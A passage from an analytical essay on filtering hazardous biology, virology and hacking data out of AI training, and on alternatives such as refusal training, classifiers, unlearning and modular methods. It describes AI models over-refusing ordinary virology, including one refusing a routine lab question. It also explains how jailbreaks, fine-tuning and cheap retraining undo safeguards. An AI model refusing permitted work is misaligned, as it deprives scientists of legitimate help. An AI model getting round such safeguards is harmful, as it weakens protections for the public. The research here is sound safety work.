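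O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A fact about a virus is precise, and a model can learn it only from the relatively few documents that contain it. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost any text or from a few examples in a prompt. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help the model recognize and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

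If a model needs examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, it might also need to know about dangerous biology to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Document filtering worked badly because its model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

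Rathi and Radford think that token filtering helps with refusal training because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. But all medical words are unfamiliar to a filtered model in much the same way. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that removed a whole field could still train its model to refuse questions about that field, but would find it harder to train the model to refuse some and answer others.

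### The cost to nearby science

Scores on general benchmarks hardly change when researchers filter biothreat text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak one barely affected it. This is some evidence that filtering spares other knowledge, but most of MMLU covers subjects such as law and history, which the filter was not meant to remove. Any serious damage would be in the sciences closest to the biothreat material.

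Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter hurt chemistry and biology most, but at their chosen threshold the effect was too small to be significant. O'Brien and colleagues also tested biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They left out MMLU's virology questions because these overlapped too much with WMDP. That made sense for their purpose, but it means that nobody counted a loss of ordinary virology knowledge, which would matter to a virologist, as a drawback of filtering.

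The removed documents are more revealing than the scores. O'Brien and colleagues printed small random samples of the mid-training documents that the weak filter removed, even after the classifier had checked for harmless ones to keep. The samples include a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an article about lung transplant rejection. They also include a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably removed a great deal of harmless text, but they consider this an engineering problem that better classifiers could solve.

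Science loses nothing when the filter removes the oil story. Removing the medical papers might do harm, and none of the general benchmarks would detect the loss of a few thousand papers on hepatitis.

Glarou and Jaggi used a finer measure of damage to a neighbouring field. They recorded how improbable the right answer was under each model, which reveals losses too small to change the number of correct answers. These are the increases in improbability for their largest models, compared with an unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean that more knowledge was lost.

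| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Single tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

With either filter, biology scores fell about a third as much as medicine scores, while scores in general subjects barely changed. Token filtering removed more medical knowledge, but the loss in biology grew almost in proportion. This fits poorly with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is the more selective method, although they also saw a slight drop in biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and the tests for the two fields may not be strictly comparable, so the ratio is rough. It still suggests that filtering removes some knowledge of nearby sciences and that this loss can easily go undetected in a test score.

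Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Biology and medicine share facts, so a model that has never read about the immune system in patients will know less about the immune system. Hazardous virology and useful virology presumably overlap even more.

### Do larger models fill the gaps?

Frontier models are far larger than any model in these experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's rerun was smaller than the work it followed, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models appear to remain the largest in a controlled public comparison. Any claim about whether filtering works better or worse beyond that size is therefore an extrapolation.

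Rathi and Radford's trend is encouraging, since the compute slowdown grew steadily up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that it could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. They also found that when they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made a good filter much less effective.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of a different way to isolate unwanted knowledge, gives a reason to doubt that filtering will keep working as models and their training data grow. It draws on research into data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If a filter misses 1 percent of hazardous documents and the training collection becomes ten times larger, ten times as many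 hazardous documents get through, so the filter would have to become more accurate to give the same protection.

I am not sure how far this argument applies to filtering. Poisoning usually plants a simple behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues' work suggests that models pick up behaviours much more easily than a body of scientific knowledge. A few stray papers might teach a large model a few facts without making it competent in virology.

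The evidence from a model closer to the frontier is discouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut, and the two did about equally well on general tests. The researchers trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss was "not off trend".

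The two models may have differed in many other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. Halving a dataset is also very different from removing a subject, because if ten papers describe the same method, a model trained on five of them can still learn it. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against filtering in general, though it is fairly good evidence that training on somewhat less biology does not keep a model from learning the subject.

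A capable model might also infer hazardous knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data. It lists as open questions whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that passes a filter, and whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Such inference is probably easiest where a few principles explain many cases, and should be harder where the knowledge consists of experimental measurements, such as how a particular change affects a particular virus.

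### Is filtering suitable for biology and chemistry?

The legal standard for suitability is low, as the Hutterite case showed. Filtering out biothreat text meets it if the aim is to reduce the knowledge an open-weight model contains when someone downloads it. Two teams using different filters lowered models' scores on hazardous biology, and the experiments with medicine show that the effect is not limited to one subject or one test.

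It is less clear whether filtering works if the aim is to stop an AI system from helping an attacker at all. A filtered model with a search tool can look up and use much of what was removed, and a determined attacker can retrain an open-weight model on the missing text, so a developer could not claim that filtering had eliminated the capability. Filtering would still help against people who lack the hazardous text or do not know what to look for, which may include most of the novices that developers worry about.

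The filter also has to be thorough. A partial reduction, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, may fail the suitability test even though near-complete removal would pass. Removing half of a hazardous literature as a compromise could deprive science of useful papers while leaving the model with most of the dangerous knowledge.

The evidence for chemistry is much thinner. Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and Chen and colleagues published one combined score. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry, and they included chemistry text among their classifier's examples of harmless material. Chemistry may also be harder to filter, because a model that understands how classes of compounds react could work out some of what it has not read. Filtering would probably reduce a model's recall of specific recipes, which may be enough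 to pass a lenient test of suitability. A developer that wants to rely on filtering for chemical weapons should test it on chemistry alone.

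## Does filtering work for hacking skills and for protein models?

The experiments on text removed written knowledge about biology or medicine from language models. Their results may not extend to computer security, where much of what an attacker needs is programming skill. A model could acquire much of that skill without reading anything about attacks. Protein models are the opposite case, because they learn from the sequences of molecules in living things, and nobody can work out the sequence of a viral protein from general principles. In October 2026, a Chinese developer reported the effects of removing security data from a very large model, and a group of researchers reported on protein models trained without viral sequences.

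### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI wanted to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, worse at hacking before publishing the weights. It planned to publish them within two weeks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard because it concerns what a release adds to the models people can already use.

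Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during later training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the company's announcement, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

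To measure the effect, the company compared the released model with a version that it had trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program. It then has three attempts to take control of the program, in the sense of making it run whatever code the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

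| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with security data removed (the released model) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removal took back 9.5 of them:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

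That is about a sixth of the gain, which slightly understates the effect of Moonshot's removal because scores near 100 percent have little room to move. The released version failed about one task in five, twice the unfiltered version's rate of about one in ten. Testers often correct for the limited room by using a logarithmic scale of the odds of solving a task, and on that scale the removal erased a little over a quarter of the gain. It also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. But most of the new hacking ability remained by any of these measures.

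### Why most of the skill survived

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. Moonshot therefore did not redo the pretraining, and whatever K3 had learned about security at that stage was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their biology text from the start of pretraining. Moonshot began with a model that could already solve a third of the exploit tasks, so its result tests only filtering that starts after pretraining.

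The removal may have done so little because of what K3 learned in pretraining, or because Moonshot's filter missed some security material, which is likely in a large collection of code. Maier's explanation, taken from the announcement, is that general coding ability carries over to hacking. In his account, nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and it gained the ability from broad coding data. This doesn't fully fit with the security tasks that Moonshot found in its own reinforcement learning. But those tasks and the security text account for only 9.5 points. The released model is still almost 48 points better than K3, and it made that gain after Moonshot had removed the security data it could identify.

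Outside tests of the released model support the idea that hacking improved along with general skill. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm:

| Test | What it covers | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding work at a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Computer security | 58% | 95% |
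| Cyber Index | Computer security, combined score | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 23% | 25% |

The model improved most on tasks that require a long series of actions, and much less on tasks that require knowing or working out a difficult answer. Moonshot's extra training apparently taught it to run a program, see what went wrong and try something else. Engineers fixing faults and intruders looking for a way in both work like this. Comparing two versions of one model can't prove that skill at fixing faults produced skill at breaking in, but it would be surprising if they were unrelated.

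Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, deliberately trained a model for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and that the model then scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of that test, so these scores can't be used to rank the two models. They suggest that a developer can produce a model that is very good at security tasks with or without intending to.

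None of this shows how much the unfiltered pretraining mattered. K3 may have learned a lot about software flaws from ordinary text but lacked the programming skill to use it until later training. If so, filtering from the start might have achieved much more. To find out, Moonshot would have to decide what counts as security text and then pretrain another model of this size. Security text is hard to define because public code is full of bug fixes, and a fix often shows a careful reader what the flaw was.

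### Tests since the weights came out

The weights have been public since 4 November on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, but no outside group appears to have tested the data removal. Fully repeating the test would require the unfiltered version, which Moonshot had good reason not to release. Outsiders could still measure how capable the released model is and how much further training it takes to restore the missing points. The second measurement would be more useful, because Moonshot's figures describe the model as released, and an attacker could modify it.

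For comparison, they would have an independent assessment of K3, which the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in July. One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 made partial progress, scoring 32 percent, but never gained full control, while the most capable models gained it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 also attacked a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the takeover in one of ten attempts.

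Moonshot's in-house test also requires gaining full control, and K3 did so in a third of the tasks. The in-house test must therefore be easier for K3, perhaps because of the hints or the choice of software. A score of 81 percent on it is a poor predictor of how K3.1 Pro would do on ExploitBench.

### Removing one programming skill and keeping its neighbours

Research using Perl as a harmless stand-in shows how closely programming skills are tied together. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to make the open-weight model Qwen3-8B unable to write Perl while keeping it good at Python and Bash. They edited the finished model rather than filtering its training data, so their results are evidence about how a model holds such skills and only indirectly about filtering.

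When they spread the edits over the whole network and tried to stop at the right moment, three of five attempts did too much damage to Bash before Perl had declined far enough. They then included Bash in the material the model was supposed to keep, but all five new attempts still damaged Bash first. Edits to a single layer reduced Perl performance in all five runs without measurable harm to the other languages. But in each case, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. The same method worked somewhat better on facts about film directors, where the broader edits also succeeded in at least two of five runs.

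Attacking and defending skills are probably harder to separate than two programming languages. Attackers and defenders use the same languages and tools, while a language like Perl has its own vocabulary and grammar.

This affects both the drawbacks and the benefits of Moonshot's data removal. The company argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But the data it removed would presumably have taught the model some of the skills needed for that work. Its published comparison is about exploits, so it doesn't show how much defenders lost.

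### Protein models without viruses

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be stored as text. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. The patterns it learns help it predict how a protein folds, or which changes would stop the protein from working. Such models are useful for designing medicines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Most of them have open weights.

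Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, tested what happens when such a model never sees viruses. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and trained 23 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their full dataset had about 49.5 million sequences. They made four filtered versions of it, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

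| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Each sequence is labeled with its organism, so the researchers did not need a classifier. Because the largest models were expensive to train, they tested only the full dataset and the two broadest filters at 3 billion parameters, and trained each model once.

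The models had three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The score for mutations was the correlation between the model's ranking of them and the ranking from laboratory experiments, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

On the first task, filtering made every model worse at viral proteins and left scores for non-viral proteins almost unchanged. In the largest model, the filter that removed all viruses lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124. On folding, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points for the others. In the earlier experiments with text, filtering caused a measurable loss in sciences closely related to the filtered one, but here there was hardly any such loss, apparently because a model learns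 very little about other proteins from viral ones.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins was wider for larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. The filtered models did not get worse as they grew. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in medical text. The protein models were also trained less than the original ESM-2, and the gap was still widening when training stopped.

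### Most of the loss was in one virus family

The averages for viral proteins combine very different results for different viral families. Among families with enough test sequences to judge, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the largest model's loss on the fill-in task. Fewer than 13,000 of the 434,907 viral sequences that the filter removed came from this family. In the mutation tests, the correlation fell by 0.342 for Retroviridae, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviridae was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss in these tests.

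The likely reason is that the unfiltered model was much better at Retroviridae than at any other virus family, so filtering had more ability to remove there. ESM-2 models are fairly weak on viruses in general, and filtering can't remove an ability that a model would not have had anyway. If a protein model were better at influenza, filtering its training data might well reduce that ability more.

The average is therefore the wrong figure for a necessity test. A developer could truthfully report that its filter made the model worse at viral proteins on average, even if the filter made almost no difference for influenza. If the purpose is to prevent help with particular pathogens, the developer has to show that the filter is suitable for those pathogens.

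A developer worried about human disease could also use a less restrictive filter, which would remove only the virus families that infect humans and leave researchers a model that can still make predictions about the viruses of bacteria. In the study's models with 650 million parameters, the narrower filters mostly harmed predictions for the families they removed, and not for other viruses. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but caused only about 1.6 times the loss across viral proteins as a whole. Nobody has checked whether narrow filters work this way at the largest model size.

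### The price of undoing the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the viral sequences they had left out. This restored almost all of the models' performance on both the fill-in and mutation tasks. The most expensive case was the fill-in task for the largest model, which took 12 to 20 hours on a single AI processor and would cost $47 to $79 at market prices. It used less than half a percent of the computing that went into the model's original training.

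Larger models cost more to restore, and the researchers think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones, though the most expensive restoration they measured cost less than a textbook. The restored model was slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would not matter to someone interested only in viruses.

The price covers only computing, not the work of finding and preparing the removed sequences. That omission is reasonable for proteins, since most of the sequences are in public databases, labeled with the name of the virus. These labels make the filter easy to build, but an attacker can also use them to find the removed sequences and reverse the filtering. With text, an attacker would have to find suitable documents and judge their quality. If the removed data were laboratory measurements that had never left a secure system, the attacker might have nothing to train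 on, however much computing power they had.

Other data can only partly replace the missing sequences. The researchers further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which no filter on viruses would have excluded. This closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral mutation tests and 33 percent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model remained behind.

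This strengthens the case for the controls on new pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, because filtering an open-weight model's training data works only while the removed data are hard to get.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of biological models already use this safeguard. Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, an exclusion similar to Tier 2. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues note that this filter made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting viral mutations but did little harm to its performance on other tasks, which agrees with their own results.

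Evo 2 is harder to assess because there is no unfiltered version. In 2025, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent, but nobody knows how much of the lost ability they restored. Moonshot did train an unfiltered version for comparison. A developer that wants to justify a filter with evidence has to do the same, if only with a smaller model.

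Filtering also depends on the model having only its training to draw on. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run, much as a chatbot searches the web. Maiwald and colleagues did not test any of these models, but they expect filtering to be less effective for them because a user could supply the viral sequences directly.

### A few documents or general skill

The calculation for Kimi can also be done for the protein models. As the unfiltered protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. With all viruses removed from the training data, it rose by 0.071. The filter prevented about 64 percent of the gain, whereas Moonshot's removal prevented about 17 percent. The comparison is loose because the protein models' gain came from larger models and Kimi's came from longer training, and Moonshot filtered only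 the later stages. The protein figure is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 87 percent.

Still, the difference is in the expected direction. A viral protein's sequence results from a long evolutionary history, and a model that hasn't seen that virus or a close relative can't reconstruct the details from general rules. Predicting such proteins depends on a small, identifiable part of the data. A filter can remove that part without much harm to the rest, though anyone who has the data can put it back.

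Exploiting software is different because a model can get better at it by practising ordinary programming, although security data improve it further. Dangerous biology probably involves both kinds of capability. A model must have read an unusual experimental result to recall it, while finding the mistake in a failed experiment draws on a broad understanding of laboratory work.

Before arguing about necessity, a developer can test whether filtering works for a given dangerous capability. It can train a model with and without the suspect data, and check whether the capability still rises with the model's general ability when the data is left out. If the capability barely rises, removing the data is a suitable measure, and the developer can then consider what would be lost by removing it. If it rises almost as fast as it does with the data, as it did for Kimi, the developer could filter much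 further only by removing ordinary programming material, and the loss to everyone who writes software would be very hard to justify.

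## Could a milder measure than removal do the job?

A filter can work and still fail a necessity test if another safeguard would protect the public with less harm to science. Under the strict reading of necessity, that safeguard must work as well as the filter, while the moderate reading allows it to work slightly less well. Some alternatives leave hazardous knowledge in the model and control how people use it. Others keep the knowledge in a part of the model, a second model or a database that only approved users can reach.

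### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. The method is inexpensive and removes nothing from the weights, so the developer can relax it later. The hard part is getting the model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones on the same subject.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 500 refusals. The model became almost useless for hazardous biology questions, but it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Results varied widely between training runs, and a developer with more resources could probably do better. Still, a safeguard this crude would deny virologists a great deal of help with ordinary work.

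Some users also get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would normally decline. If the model's weights are open, they don't need a jailbreak because they can train the refusals away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues argue that refusal training could plausibly work only where people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

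### Checking requests and answers

Developers of closed models add classifiers that read the conversation and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless queries.

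The newer version works in two stages. A check that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. This adds about 1 percent to the computing required. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on many harmful questions. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set a high standard for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

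During a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. That is impressive, but the figure averages over all users. If one harmless query in a thousand concerned advanced virology, the system could refuse half of those and no others, and the overall rate would be the same.

Biologists have had a much worse experience than the average suggests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked biology requests broadly and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false alarms for legitimate users and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The broad block let Anthropic release the model to everyone else.

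In a small test described in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked six models to research a method for breaking open human cells in a patient's sample, which helps when studying the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered and scored 75 percent, and two open-weight models scored 85 percent. The test used a single question, and the graders already found the safeguards frustrating. But it suggests that a classifier can inconvenience a scientist without withholding anything from an attacker, who could use the same open-weight models.

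Classifiers can't protect a model with open weights, since anyone who runs it can leave them out. They also have gaps when the weights are closed. In its May 2025 report on the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed theft of the weights and abuse of exemptions for trusted users among the remaining routes to sustained help with a weapon, though it considered these unlikely. It also said its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance.

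### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when the text concerns the unwanted subject. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of that subject. A developer can apply either to a finished model, which costs far less than training a new one on filtered data.

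The main weakness of unlearning is that the knowledge comes back quickly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and his co-authors removed biology from small models, then retrained them on biology articles until they matched a model from which nothing had been removed. This took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data. The unlearned model had evidently kept much of its knowledge of biology.

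An unlearned model also tends to give wrong answers where a model trained to refuse would decline. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a model treated with RMU got 91 percent of hazardous questions wrong when it had to write out its answers, but AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 14 percent of its answers overall. A test that counts only correct answers would make unlearning look safer than it is.

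Unlearning may add some protection to a closed model, because users normally cannot retrain it freely. For open-weight models, it is a poor substitute for filtering the training data.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee and colleagues' own method, Token Inoculation, starts from the opposite idea, that a model must know hazardous material well to refuse precisely. In the first of its two stages, the researchers inserted a special marker before the more hazardous sentences in hazardous biology papers, about 40 percent of all the sentences, and then continued pretraining on those papers. A program chose which sentences to mark by comparing their wording with two lists of keywords.

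In the second stage, the model trained on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the marker, followed by refusals. It thus learned to refuse such questions unless the marker is present. The developer never supplies the marker for public users, and typing it into a question made the model refuse slightly more often.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent. The first two columns of scores come from multiple-choice tests, in which a refusal counts as a wrong answer, and the last two from questions that the model answered in its own words:

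| Safeguard | Hazardous biology, correct | Biology, virology and non-science subjects, correct | Hazardous questions, usable detail given | Ordinary virology, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 | 34.3 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 24.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 | 29.5 |

Token Inoculation preserved the most useful knowledge, but the model revealed usable hazardous detail about twice as often as with plain refusal training. A strict reader of the necessity test would reject it as less effective, but a moderate reader might prefer it. It hinders virologists less but still considerably, since the model refused 30 percent of ordinary virology questions in the written test.

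Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the second stage from 30 to 100 percent and found a moderate correlation (0.54) between how much hazardous biology a model knew and how well it refused only hazardous questions. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models had trouble distinguishing the branches of medicine.

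The method is meant only for closed models, because anyone with the weights would have the hazardous knowledge and control over the marker. Lee and colleagues say an open release would need other defences.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

Gradient routing confines most of a model's knowledge of a chosen subject to a reserved set of weights. During training, it blocks some of the changes to the model's weights, which are calculated from quantities called gradients, so that training on text about that subject changes mainly the reserved weights. The developer can later remove most of the knowledge by setting those weights to zero.

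*Beyond Data Filtering* tested a version of this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, along with one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another. With these set to zero, the model knew less biology than one trained without any biology articles, but more about medicine, chemistry and the environment than one trained with a stricter filter that removed those subjects too. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens, as many as for the stricter filter. But the model needed about 5 percent more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

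Gradient routing also worked well when a classifier had missed some of the text, whereas with filtering, a model learns from everything the filter misses. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed the model's Spanish. It was left knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, they apparently absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish as well.

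### How GRAM works

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They developed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

Before training starts, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each restricted subject. The main experiment had four: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The ordinary neurons in each layer form the core. If *h*<sub>in</sub> is the information that enters this part of the layer, the output is

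$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where each *E* is the calculation performed by the core or a module, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. One time in five, the software also switches on a module chosen at random, so that the core works well with or without modules. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the result, and the core learns from it half the time.

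This last setting is a compromise. In a trial with children's stories, never letting the core learn from a restricted topic gave the cleanest removal, but made the model worse at the topic when the topic's module was on. Always letting the core learn made the model better at the topic, but the removal less clean.

After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations, from general knowledge alone to all four subjects. A hospital laboratory could use a model with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off. A developer would have to train 16 models to offer the same choice by filtering the training data.

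### How well GRAM works

Roland and colleagues measured performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80 percent of its training. These are the results for the children's stories, in which four of 48 topics were restricted:

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
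| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM gave almost the same results as filtering, whereas brief retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. The ratios for removed topics are high because a model can predict much of any children's story without having read other stories on the same topic.

The main experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Switching off a module again worked about as well as filtering. A further test used models half that size and removed the labels from half of the training data. The ratio for restricted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most useful advantage, because no developer can label a frontier model's training data perfectly.

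Finally, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and on the removed subjects both methods fell further behind an ordinary model as size increased. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. Safety depends on a model's absolute ability, so a frontier model with a module switched off could still be too capable in the removed subject.

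The researchers also don't know whether the trend continues at frontier scale, or whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They measured how well models predict text, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. They add that GRAM would complicate production training, and that possibly no method can separate a dangerous capability from closely related useful ones. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

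Their simulated attacker was also weak. It used about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. The results therefore show that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but they give little evidence about a large one.

A developer using GRAM could delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. The public would get roughly the same model that filtering would have produced, while approved scientists could use the full version on the developer's servers. This makes GRAM a milder measure than filtering for those scientists, but not for people who depend on the open version. GRAM also adds a risk that filtering doesn't, because anyone who stole the full version would get the modules too.

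### A general model and a specialist one

A simpler arrangement is to train one model on filtered data for general use, then train a copy further on the restricted subject for approved specialists. The developer pays for the expensive pretraining only once. Each full copy needs its own servers, which is wasteful if few people use it. Storing the specialist knowledge in a small add-on to the general model can reduce this cost.

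Roland and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a common type of add-on. It did about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels, but worse when they combined several add-ons, so it would suit a virologist better than someone who needed both virology and cybersecurity. A model may also learn a subject less well if it is trained on it only at the end. The difference was small in these experiments, but the add-ons had little new material to learn.

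A separate general model is as safe to publish as any other filtered model, because the restricted text has never influenced its weights. But people who need the specialist model and cannot get approval, such as students or scientists at small institutions, have to do without it.

### A database for approved users

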